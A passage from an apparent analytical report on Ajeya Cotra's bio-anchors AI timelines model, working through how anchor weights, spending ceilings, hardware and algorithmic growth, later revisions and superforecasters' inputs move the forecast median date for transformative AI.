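| Long horizon | 1e37 | 15% | 80% | 2055 | 2053 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% | 2071 | 2069 | 2060 | 2038 |

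The running total passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the median is 2045. Because each anchor is a single point, the total reaches 90% exactly at the evolution anchor and stays there.

Moving 20 points of weight from the medium horizon to the short horizon brings the running total to 55% at the genome anchor, and the median becomes 2040. If the 20 points go to the long horizon instead, the total is only 45% after the medium-horizon anchor, and the median becomes 2055. The shift toward later dates is larger, ten years rather than five, because the next anchor on that side is further away and growth is slower by then.

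The cumulative total is 35% just before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% just after it, so moving up to 15 points in either direction would not have changed the median date. Someone who tried moving 10 points would conclude that the weights don't matter, while someone who tried 20 would conclude that they matter a great deal. Both results come from assigning each anchor a single date.

The example doesn't depend much on the choice of medians. Cotra's own medians for the short horizon, genome and long horizon are 1e31, 3e33 and 1e38 FLOP, which give dates of 2035, 2041 and 2059. The combined median is still 2045 before the weights change, and the two changes in weight move it to 2041 or 2059.

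### How the ceiling shapes the late tail

In the example, the ceiling does not affect the three anchors that arrive before 2042. It delays the medium-horizon anchor by about one year, the long-horizon anchor by five and the evolution anchor by ten. A ceiling therefore delays the late tail of the forecast much more than the median.

The exact height of the ceiling matters less than whether there is one. Once spending has reached the ceiling, effective compute is proportional to the ceiling. Tripling it adds 0.48 orders of magnitude, equal to 1.9 years of growth at 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. This moves the dates for the long-horizon and evolution anchors about two years earlier. The medium-horizon anchor's date moves only about one year earlier, because it now falls before spending reaches the new ceiling in about 2045.

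Cotra's range for the ratio of project cost to training cost puts the spending ceiling between 0.5% and 2.5% of GDP. A 2.5% ceiling would bring the later dates forward by 1.6 years and a 0.5% ceiling would delay them by 1.2 years, a total spread of 2.8 years.

Removing the ceiling altogether has a larger effect, but the result is hard to believe. The evolution anchor would arrive in 2060 only if spending kept doubling every two years until then, when a single training run would cost about $210 trillion, three times the projected size of the American economy. Spending would have to hit some limit well before that.

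*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* takes a related approach but does not combine anchors by weight. It plots how much computation would become available this century under different rates of price decline and different maximum budgets. A reader can then compare each curve with a requirement, such as the amount of computation evolution performed.

A ceiling might also apply to hardware progress. A commenter on *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes around 25 years to double. If both trends continued, one factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080, so manufacturers would have to slow down long before then. The commenter estimated that if factory spending had driven the recent hardware trend, the doubling time of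 FLOP per dollar could lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20. Another participant replied that factories had also become more productive, which had kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

If hardware progress slowed to a 20-year doubling time in 2042, growth in the example would fall from 0.25 to about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor only two years later, in 2046 or 2047, but would reach the evolution anchor in about 2090 instead of 2071. Assumptions about growth after 2040 can therefore shift the late tail by decades while barely changing the median.

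### How faster growth shrinks the disagreement

Growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, or nearly elevenfold, is closer to the growth in effective compute observed after 2020. At that rate, with no spending ceiling, effective compute reaches the six anchors between 2026 and 2038, and the median is 2032. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the medium horizon to the short horizon makes the median 2031, and moving them to the long horizon makes it 2035. These two medians are four years apart, compared with 15 at the original growth rate.

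Leaving out the ceiling is more questionable here than in the slower case, because rapid spending growth reaches it sooner. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites an estimate by Carey that the 2018 spending trend would reach 1% of American GDP within 3.5 to 10 years. If spending supplied about half of the growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, it would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to the 1% ceiling by about 2030, and total growth would then fall by almost half. The genome anchor would still arrive in 2031, but the long-horizon anchor would arrive in 2039 instead of 2035, so the medians would span about eight years. The weights would still matter less than in the original example, but more than the calculation without a ceiling suggests.

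### Why the full model gives 2052

The simplified example gives 2045, seven years before Cotra's median, mainly because her anchors are broad distributions rather than single values. For the lifetime anchor, for instance, she multiplied the brain's computation by a factor with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

A point anchor contributes all its weight when its median requirement becomes affordable. A distribution contributes only half. To see the effect, give every anchor in the example a bell-shaped spread on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of three orders. When the medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in late 2044, the combined probability is now 46% instead of 65%:

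- The medium-horizon anchor has contributed 15 of its 30 points.
- The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have contributed about 28 of their 35, since each still has some chance of needing more computation than its median.
- The long-horizon and evolution anchors have contributed 3 of their 25, from the low ends of their distributions.

Replacing point anchors with spread-out ones moves the median from 2045 to about 2047, but it also brings the early tail forward. The forecast reaches 10% in about 2031, the same year as in Cotra's model, rather than in 2037. Much of that 10% comes from the chance that the short-horizon, genome or medium-horizon requirement is far below its median. The probability of TAI within ten years therefore depends on the width of each anchor as well as its weight.

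Spreading out the anchors also removes the sudden jumps. Moving 20 points from the medium horizon to the short horizon now gives a median of 2044, and moving them to the long horizon gives 2050, a range of six years instead of 15.

The formula for the median predicts these shifts well. In the combined forecast's median year, the short, medium and long horizons have probabilities of 84%, 56% and 25%, and the combined curve rises by 2.1 points a year. Moving 20 points of weight from the medium horizon to the short one should bring the median forward by 0.2 × 28 / 2.1, or 2.7 years, and the full recalculation gives 2.8. Moving them to the long horizon instead should delay the median by 3.0 years, and the recalculation gives 3.2. Growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude a year with no ceiling would reduce the whole range to about a year and a half.

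That leaves a gap of about five years between 2047 and 2052, partly because Cotra limited algorithmic progress. In the simplified example, every anchor's requirement keeps falling, so by 2052 the short-horizon requirement is almost four orders of magnitude lower than in 2020, although Cotra allowed a drop of only two. Applying Cotra's limit to each anchor moves the median to about 2049.

The rest probably comes mostly from the shape of the trends. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's model as using curves for prices, spending and algorithms that flatten gradually as they near their limits. The example keeps each trend at full speed until it stops, so spending, for instance, reaches its ceiling in 2042 rather than around 2050 as in Cotra's projection. Once most of the algorithmic gains have run out, effective compute grows by only about 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, so a developer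 that spends half as much as the example assumes reaches the same effective compute roughly two years later.

### When the earliest date is the right answer

A mixture is the right way to combine hypotheses when exactly one of them is true. Cotra's weights meet this condition because only one anchor can describe the *minimum* compute requirement. She also defines the anchors by amount of computation rather than by method, so if researchers succeed with a training run of about the size the medium-horizon anchor predicts, that anchor counts as correct even if the run looks nothing like the one she described.

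When several routes could each lead to TAI, the arrival date is the earliest of their dates. Let Gᵢ(t) be the probability that route i has succeeded by year t. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one has succeeded is

1 − (1 − G₁(t)) × (1 − G₂(t)) × …

If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of success by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 75%. A weighted average of the two probabilities would be 50%, whatever the weights.

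Routes are rarely independent, since a shortage of chips or a new regulation could delay all of them. The combined probability is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, but it is always at least that of the most likely route alone, which a weighted average can't exceed. So the earliest date is never later than the one the mixture gives, and is usually sooner.

A forecaster can easily make this mistake by asking how likely each approach is to work. Suppose the forecaster gives short-horizon training a 40% chance of working once it is affordable, medium-horizon training 60% and long-horizon training 80%. These add up to 180%, so the forecaster scales them down to weights of 22%, 33% and 44%. With the dates in the worked example, the mixture gives a 22% chance of TAI by 2037, even though short-horizon training is affordable by then and the forecaster gives it a 40% chance of working.

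The scaling also brings the mixture to 100% by 2055, although the forecaster gives long-horizon training a 20% chance of failing. If a longer horizon would work whenever a shorter one does, the correct probabilities are 40% by 2037, 60% by 2045 and 80% by 2055. The weights are then the differences between successive probabilities: 40% for the short horizon and 20% each for the medium and long horizons, with 20% left over. Cotra calculated her long-horizon and evolution weights by the same kind of subtraction.

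The opposite mistake is to treat Cotra's weights as independent chances of success. The formula for the earliest date would then give a 63% chance that at least one of the six anchors works, instead of the correct 90%. Her weights already account for the overlap between the anchors, so the formula would correct for it again.

Specialized systems that together transform the economy would be another route to TAI, one that Cotra's forecast for a single large model doesn't cover. Adding a route can only raise the probability of TAI by a given year. If this one had an independent 20% chance of succeeding by 2050, combining it with the 47% from Cotra's curve would give a probability of about 58%. Averaging the two figures with equal weights would instead give about 34%, wrongly implying that an extra route makes TAI less likely.

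## What happens when the weights are changed

Cotra considered median TAI dates from about 2040 to 2080 plausible. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), which checks Karnofsky's forecast against the reports it is based on, puts the later end at 2090. It also lists Cotra's ranges for the probability of TAI as 2% to 45% by 2036 and 60% to 90% by 2100.

These ranges don't isolate the effect of the weights. Cotra published separate spreadsheets for her conservative and aggressive forecasts, in which users can set the weights, hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In the worked example from the previous section, we can change the weights alone. The version of that example with spread-out anchors and Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress has a median of 2049, and all the recalculations below start from it.

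### How far the weights alone can move the median

Raising the residual weight from 10% to 25%, which Cotra thought defensible, delays the median from 2049 to 2056 if the extra 15 points come from the six anchors in proportion to their weights. She could also understand cutting the total probability on the long-horizon anchor and those requiring less compute from 80% to a third. That change moves the median from 2049 to 2070 if the evolution anchor gets the difference. Making both changes moves it to 2076. Weights that Cotra found understandable can therefore delay the median by 27 years without any slowdown in growth, which is almost as long as the gap between 2052 and 2080.

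Changing the weights in the other direction has less effect. Moving all the weight from the medium horizon, long horizon and evolution anchors to the short horizon gives a median of 2039, because even the short-horizon requirement doesn't become affordable until the late 2030s. That is ten years earlier, which is about the gap between 2040 and Cotra's best guess. But it requires discarding anchors that she gave 55% of the probability. A median of 2040 is much easier to reach with faster growth or lower requirements.

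Changing an anchor's weight can also shift the tail of the forecast a great deal while barely moving the median. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* points out that the evolution anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which animals evolved, so it may be too low to serve as an upper bound. If a forecaster accepts this and moves all 10 points from the evolution anchor to "none of these", the median comes about three months later, but the probability of TAI by 2100 falls from 88% to 79%.

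### Forecasters who changed several inputs at once

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020. He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that a model with so few parameters would follow the same scaling pattern as ordinary networks. He gave 30% to the short horizon, 40% to the medium and 10% to the long. Shah reasoned that even if a scientist takes a year to produce one data point's worth of research, a year of 40-hour weeks is only about 2,000 hours, which is near the bottom of the long-horizon band, and he considered that a large overestimate.

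Those weights favor an earlier date, but Shah's median was about 2055. He expected developers to spend less than Cotra projected. He noted that a $1 billion training run in 2025 could imply a $10 billion project, about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time. He also allowed for delays from public opposition and from making a system reliable.

Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) makes larger changes. It presents three sets of inputs: a best guess, an aggressive version, and an "independent impression" that allows for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model. The best guess has a median of 2036. It assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's forecast, and that a transformative model would run at about a third of the brain's speed, compared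 with ten times in Cotra's. This 1.5 order-of-magnitude difference in speed lowers the training requirement for the three horizon anchors by about 2.7 orders, or seven years of growth at 0.39 orders a year.

We can separate the two kinds of change by running the worked example with each set of weights while keeping Cotra's growth rates and requirements fixed. The calculation for Shah leaves the lifetime anchor's weight at 5%.

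| Forecast | Weight on anchors cheaper than medium horizon | Medium horizon | More expensive anchors and "none" | Shift in median from weights alone | Shift in the full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 35% | 30% | 35% | – | – |
| Shah | 35% | 40% | 25% | 3 years earlier | 3 years later |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 35% | 35% | 30% | 3 years earlier | 16 years earlier |
| Hobbhahn, independent impression | 41% | 31% | 28% | 4 years earlier | 11 years earlier |
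| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 57% | 20% | 23% | 7 years earlier | 20 years earlier |

The weights account for only a small part of Hobbhahn's shifts, and would account for even less at Hobbhahn's own, faster growth rates. Hobbhahn's best-guess weights differ considerably from Cotra's, with twice as much on the lifetime anchor and almost nothing on the genome anchor, but the total on the lower-compute anchors is 35% in both. The median depends much more on how much weight lies on each side of it than on how the weight is divided within a side.

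Hobbhahn advises readers to ignore the exact weights in the independent impression, because they stand in for considerations the model can't represent. A weight used this way is no longer the probability that an anchor is correct, and nobody can check it against evidence about training. In December 2023, Hobbhahn added that even the aggressive forecast now looked too slow, and Hobbhahn moved the median to 2030 or earlier.

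### Kokotajlo's argument for low requirements

A forecaster can also change the distribution of requirements without deciding on each anchor separately. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that a project on the scale of AlphaStar could use 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23. He asks how likely it is that developers would then have built TAI by the end of 2020. The median of Cotra's distribution is near 1e35 FLOP, which implies an answer of about 50%. Kokotajlo answered 90%, lowered from 99% to allow for other people's views and his own blind spots.

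He based this on five projects that such computers would allow:

- a game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on the roughly 30,000 games in an online store
- a much larger successor to GPT-3, with many copies dividing up tasks and checking each other's work
- a simulation of evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than the original to fit the budget
- an automated search through engineering designs, tested in detailed simulations
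- a search through simulated brains, starting from a rough scan of a real one

Kokotajlo thought that each would probably produce something transformative, so 1e35 FLOP would be too little only if all five failed.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the projects would fail for separate reasons. In a later comment on *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo gave a 20% chance that larger models would stop performing better, which would probably make both the language model and the game player fail. Shah objected to the simulated brains. He noted that a much smaller search for a simulated worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, running 100 generations of 100 brains for a day each, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced one that worked. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, and that this was the least promising of the five projects, though he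 still gave it better than even odds. Shah also had a broader doubt: engineers seldom design much better artifacts than evolution does, and reproducing evolution's compute-intensive ones could take more than twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute.

Kokotajlo also calculated how this disagreement changes the median date. Suppose the probability below 1e35 FLOP rises from 50% to 80%, and every part of the distribution below that point grows in proportion. Each probability in the early part of Cotra's curve is then multiplied by 1.6, so the new median falls where the old curve stood at 31%. That is shortly after 2040, about ten years earlier than the old median.

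Raising the figure to 90% multiplies the early probabilities by 1.8 and moves the median to the year when the old curve reached 28%, which is only another year or two earlier. Kokotajlo had a different reason for thinking ten years was an underestimate. Scaling the probabilities in proportion leaves a sudden drop just above 1e35 FLOP, but anyone who found 1e35 very likely to be enough would also put more probability on much smaller amounts.

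### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2022, Cotra revised her personal forecast, which had been close to the model's output two years earlier.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% probability | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Probability by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% probability | about 2064 | about 2050 |

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered the bar for TAI. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. If AI researchers would need ten years to build an artificial scientist, automated AI developers that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. A reader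 objected that AI research also depends on computation for experiments, so replacing the human labor might not speed it up nearly as much.

The lower bar also weakened the case for long horizons, which depended on a model needing to learn unfamiliar skills about as fast as a person. Cotra had seen little evidence since 2020 that developers could train this ability without a lot of compute. But a model that speeds up AI research by writing code may not need it, because it can stick to tasks much like those in its training data. She therefore gave short horizons more weight.

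She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. A language model gets feedback about once per subjective second, compared with every 32 seconds in the middle of the short-horizon band, so the new anchor needs about 1.5 orders of magnitude less computation. The anchor allows for training beyond text prediction but assumes this would add little computation.

The other changes concerned affordability. Cotra found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar was about 9.4 times too low, the product of three corrections of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. She also expected growth to be faster than in the past trends she had extended, because profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and early AI systems would help with the research.

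DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla language model pointed toward later dates. It showed that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models. Cotra's method fixes the model's size based on the brain, so more data per parameter means a higher compute requirement. Readers found it odd that a more efficient training method would delay TAI. If a forecaster instead fixes the level of performance the model must reach, the same discovery lowers the compute requirement.

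Only two of these changes, the greater emphasis on short horizons and the new language-model anchor, are clearly changes to the weights. The lower bar changes the target and the size of the model needed to reach it. The other large changes affect how much computation a developer can buy.

The worked example gives a rough comparison between changing the weights and correcting an input. Correcting computation per dollar by a factor of ten moves the median from 2049 to 2043. If Cotra had instead moved 20 points of weight from the medium horizon to a language-model anchor at 1e30 FLOP, the median would have moved to 2044. Both changes together move it to 2040, nine years earlier rather than the eleven that adding the two shifts would suggest. Spending in the example grows quickly until it reaches its ceiling in 2042, so once one change has brought the median close to that year, the other moves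 it less. The number of years attributed to the weights therefore depends on which change the forecaster makes first.

Growth in spending also shaped the later part of the revised forecast. Cotra's probabilities rise by almost four percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only one a year until 2050. Some readers found this slowdown too abrupt. Cotra answered that the rapid growth in spending could not last, so if it had not produced TAI by the 2040s, the probability would rise more slowly. The readers agreed but pointed out that nobody knows when spending will slow down, and that averaging over the possible dates would give a smoother curve.

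### Whether the high and low anchors cancel out

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that removing every anchor except the medium horizon would barely change the model's estimates.

The medium-horizon anchor alone gives roughly the same median as the full distribution. Its median requirement is 3e34 FLOP, and the full distribution's is about 1e35, half an order of magnitude higher. In the worked example, giving the medium horizon all the weight moves the median from 2049 to 2045. If "none of these" keeps its 10% and the medium horizon gets the rest, the median is 2047.

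The cancellation comes from Cotra's weights. She put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium horizon, and 35% on those that require more and "none of these" combined, so the median had to fall within the medium horizon's range. Hobbhahn's aggressive weights put 57% on the anchors that require less compute, which moves the example's median to 2041. Keeping only the medium horizon would then delay the median by four years instead of bringing it forward by four.

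The effects of changing the weights don't cancel in the tails, because the anchors with low compute requirements supply most of the early probability and those with high requirements supply most of the late probability. In the example, the chance of TAI by 2030 is 9% with all the anchors and 4% with the medium horizon alone. By 2100, the figures are 88% and 99%. The medium horizon alone reaches 90% in 2073, while the full mixture never does. Although their medians are only four years apart, the two versions would have quite different implications for a funder deciding whether to prepare for TAI within ten years.

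The medians for the short and long horizons are five to seven orders of magnitude apart, which is 13 to 18 years at Cotra's projected growth rate. Alexander also argues that differences between horizons are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude the model has to cross, but they seem small only after the weights have averaged them.

### Revising the weights on evidence

If an anchor gives a high probability to TAI by some year, and the year passes without TAI, the anchor should lose weight. Bayes' rule determines how much. Multiply each anchor's old weight by the probability that it gave to what actually happened, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%:

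new weight of anchor i ∝ wᵢ × (1 − Fᵢ(t))

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that anchor i's requirement is affordable by year t, assuming someone would then build TAI immediately. In the worked example, the probability by 2030 is 65% for the lifetime anchor, 17% for the short horizon and 4% for the medium horizon. If 2030 passed without TAI, the lifetime anchor's weight would fall from 5% to 2%, and the short horizon's from 20% to 18%. The medium horizon's weight would rise from 30% to 32%, and the weight on "none of these" from 10% to 11%. Each anchor's distribution would also exclude the years that had passed. Together, these changes would move the combined median from 2049 to 2052.

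The update should depend on how much computation developers have used, not on the date. If effective compute in 2030 had already reached the level projected for 2037, the short-horizon anchor would lose about half its probability instead of a sixth. The update is weaker if developers might not have used the computation they could afford. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone would have attempted a large enough training run, the lifetime anchor's 65% would count as about 33%.

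Cotra made a rough version of this update in 2020, when she removed requirements so low that some company would probably have met them already. She called it a loose approximation of Bayes' rule and recognized that an anchor that loses probability this way should also lose weight. She described the evidence on the lifetime anchor as almost a twofold update, but the cut removed only about 30% of that anchor's distribution, which strictly implies a factor of about 1.4. The difference is small in practice. Given the anchor's final weight of 5%, its starting weight would have been about 7% with the smaller factor and 9% with the larger. Any update to Cotra's weights today should count only the evidence since 2020, because the weights already reflect the absence of TAI before then.

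Progress short of TAI is harder to use, because the anchors say little about what less capable models should be able to do. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had been unsure what her framework implied for the near future, and gave the example of asking how well a mouse would write code if breeders had selected mice for coding. The change in her probability of TAI by 2036 does correspond to a definite strength of evidence:

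(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

By this measure, what Cotra had learned was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio is 1.5. She calculated both ratios from her old and new probabilities, which differ because of further thought as well as new observations. The ratios therefore show how far she changed her mind and aren't independent evidence for the change.

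Alexander treats the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a horizon of seconds, as ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But effective horizon length concerns how soon a model gets feedback in training, which is different from the length of the tasks it can complete. A model trained mostly on short-horizon feedback might still learn to complete long tasks, and if such a model became transformative, the short-horizon anchor would be correct. A training run that used far more compute than the anchor requires and still failed to produce TAI would be stronger evidence against it.

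Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, applied the same principle to simpler forecasts in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". Davidson treats the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a series of trials, which might each be a year of research. An update rule determines how the chance of success falls with each failure. If the chance in the first year is p, one such rule makes the chance after n failed years

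1 / (1/p + n)

Several rules are reasonable, so Davidson gives each a weight and then adjusts the weights by how likely each rule made it that AGI would not have arrived yet. Suppose that the trials begin in 1956, when the field of AI got its name, and that a forecaster gives equal weight to two rules, one with a first-year chance of AGI of 1 in 100 and the other with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The chance of no AGI in the first 64 years was 61% under the first rule and 94% under the second, so by 2020 their weights have become 39% and 61%. The rules give chances of 8.9% and 1.5% for the next 16 years, so the combined forecast for AGI by 2036 is 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal. Davidson combined more rules and estimated 8% by 2036, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, compared with 18% in Cotra's best guess.

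## Superforecasters' growth and spending estimates put through the model

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, made it possible to test Cotra's growth and spending inputs separately from the anchors and their weights. It had 169 participants. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other subjects related to existential risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* instead gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants worked in teams and exchanged written arguments before settling on their forecasts.

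Three of the questions roughly matched inputs to Cotra's model:

- the lowest price of computing speed on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050
- the amount spent on computation for the largest AI experiment by the same dates
- the gain in training efficiency by 2024 and 2030 over AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012

Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions. They gave forecasts at several percentiles for every date, and Hadshar took the group's median for each percentile. The "aggressive" inputs below combine the forecasters' 5th percentile for hardware prices with their 95th for spending and efficiency, and the "conservative" inputs do the opposite. The growth rates come from comparing the forecasts for different years.

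| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Forecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
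| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

The largest disagreement is over spending. If the cost of a training run starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050, while Cotra projects 1% of American GDP, or about $500 billion, for that year. The aggressive inputs give only about $1 billion in 2050, the amount Cotra expected in 2025.

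Cotra worked backwards from what companies could raise, but many of the forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Some also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the cost of larger models.

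### What the model gave

Hadshar put these values into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept everything else the same, including the anchors, their weights, the 1% spending ceiling and the limits on algorithmic progress. The 2100 figure for the median inputs comes from Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines.

| Probability that enough compute is affordable | Cotra's inputs | Forecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
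|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 61% | 71% | 31% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

The median moved by about 40 years with no change to the weights. The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their aggressive values produced a 51% probability by 2050, slightly above Cotra's. Between 14 and 21 experts answered these questions, and only five or six of them specialized in AI.

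The superforecasters' aggressive inputs nearly isolate the effect of spending. Their hardware prices halve almost as fast as Cotra's, and their other two non-spending inputs favor earlier AI more than hers do. The probability by 2050 is still 14 points lower than with her inputs, so their lower spending must reduce it by more than 14 points.

### Changing one input at a time

Hadshar attributes most of the gap between the two forecasts to the halving time of hardware prices and the doubling time of spending, with spending the biggest driver. We can see why in the worked example with spread-out anchors and Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. That example has a median of 2049. With all five of the forecasters' median inputs, it gives 4% by 2030, 17% by 2050, 65% by 2100 and a median of 2085, all fairly close to the full spreadsheet's results.

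You can test an input by starting from Cotra's values and changing only that input to the forecasters' value, or by starting from the forecasters' values and changing only that input back to Cotra's. In the example, spending doubles every two years under Cotra's assumptions, slightly faster than the 2.5 years in the spreadsheet.

| Input changed | Cotra's values, one replaced: median | Cotra's values, one replaced: probability by 2050 | Forecasters' values, one restored: median |
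|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | 52% | 2085 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2059 | 35% | 2056 |
| Halving time of hardware prices | 2060 | 41% | 2067 |
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | 2051 | 49% | 2071 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 2047 | 54% | 2087 |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2048 | 53% | 2085 |

Starting from Cotra's values, slower spending growth lowers the probability by 2050 more than any other change. Slower hardware progress delays the median by one year more than slower spending growth does, because spending reaches its ceiling in 2042 and almost all later growth in raw computation comes from cheaper hardware.

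Starting from the forecasters' values, the doubling time of spending matters most. Restoring its original value brings the median forward by 29 years, compared with 18 for hardware prices and 14 for the cost of the 2025 run. A developer that starts at $35 million is about four orders of magnitude below the spending ceiling. It reaches the ceiling in 2053 if spending doubles every two years, but in about 2190 if spending doubles every 8.4 years, because the ceiling rises with GDP in the meantime.

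The low starting cost and the slow growth in spending also reinforce each other. Replacing only the starting cost in Cotra's version delays the median by about two years, because rapid growth soon makes up the difference. With slow growth as well, the developer never catches up and has about 1,900 times less to spend in 2050 than Cotra projected. Slower hardware progress reduces the computation per dollar by a factor of only about 15 over the same 25 years.

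Changing the rate of algorithmic progress makes little difference in either direction because Cotra limits the total improvement for each anchor, whatever the halving time. Every anchor reaches its limit by 2085 at both Cotra's rate and the forecasters'.

This result depends on the structure of Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with a 2023 model from Epoch AI, which estimates the compute requirement from how language models' performance improves with scale. The superforecasters' inputs moved its median from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' inputs moved it to 2052. When Hadshar changed one input at a time, spending growth again had the largest effect, but algorithmic progress had nearly as large an effect. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but their rate was only about half of Epoch AI's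 default of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

If we keep the forecasters' inputs in the worked example and move 20 percentage points of weight from the medium horizon to either the short or the long horizon, the median shifts by less than four years. The growth and spending inputs shifted it by 36 years. Their effect depends on the compute requirement, though. They delay the year when the lifetime anchor's median requirement becomes affordable from 2027 to 2032, and the medium-horizon anchor's from 2045 to 2081.

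### How well the questions fit the model

None of the tournament questions exactly matched an input to Cotra's model. The hardware question used a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's 2022 estimate of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar included large companies' discounts, which she put at a factor of two or three. The question also left out savings specific to machine learning, such as arithmetic with fewer digits and less movement of data between chips and memory. Part of the apparent disagreement about the halving time therefore arises because the two sides were estimating different quantities. Hadshar thinks the longer-run disagreement comes mostly from how likely each side considered new technologies such as optical computing.

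Some forecasters also had poor data. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table and so predicted future prices higher than those already available.

The model needs growth rates up to 2100, but the hardware and spending questions stopped at 2050 and the algorithm question at 2030. Hadshar extended the rates implied by those forecasts across the rest of the century. For algorithms, this applies a rate based on six years of expected progress to a 75-year period, though Cotra's limits keep the error from growing very large.

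The algorithm question also covered only image recognition, and Cotra had lengthened the halving times observed on such narrow tasks before applying them to TAI. As a check, Hadshar estimated this adjustment at a factor of about 1.7 and applied it to the forecasters' figure, raising the halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years. This made no significant difference to the output, as expected from the worked example.

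Hadshar treats the aggressive and conservative bounds as equivalent to a 90% interval, but each bound combines extreme answers to three questions. If the three outcomes were independent, all of them would be at least as favorable as the aggressive values only about once in 8,000 cases. The bounds would be closer to a 90% interval if the outcomes tended to move together, for instance because an AI boom raised spending and also paid for better chips and algorithms.

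The 2090 median also does not represent what the superforecasters believed about TAI. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% probability of TAI by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, which defined TAI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, their median probability for the same date was 3.75%. They gave only 3% to the same growth by 2100, which is inconsistent with giving 3.75% to it by 2070. They gave 13% to artificial general intelligence by 2070. Hadshar's companion post reports that in the tournament itself, their median date for an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests was 2060. Answers that vary this much with the wording are weak evidence about the date, but they do suggest that the superforecasters would have rejected Cotra's model as a whole.

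### Early signs on spending

The spending forecast was probably too low on the day the tournament closed. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the superforecasters submitted a final median of $35 million for the end of 2024. The superforecasters could not easily have known this, because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4. Hadshar still found it striking that their forecasts had already proved wrong by 2023, since they had made them two years after Cotra made hers and for an earlier date. Epoch AI's estimate of computation per dollar was also outside the superforecasters' 90% interval by then, so Cotra's 2022 figure for that input was certain to prove more accurate than theirs. Hadshar did not judge which forecast of the largest training run's cost would be more accurate, because Cotra's $1 billion was still more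 than ten times the latest estimate.

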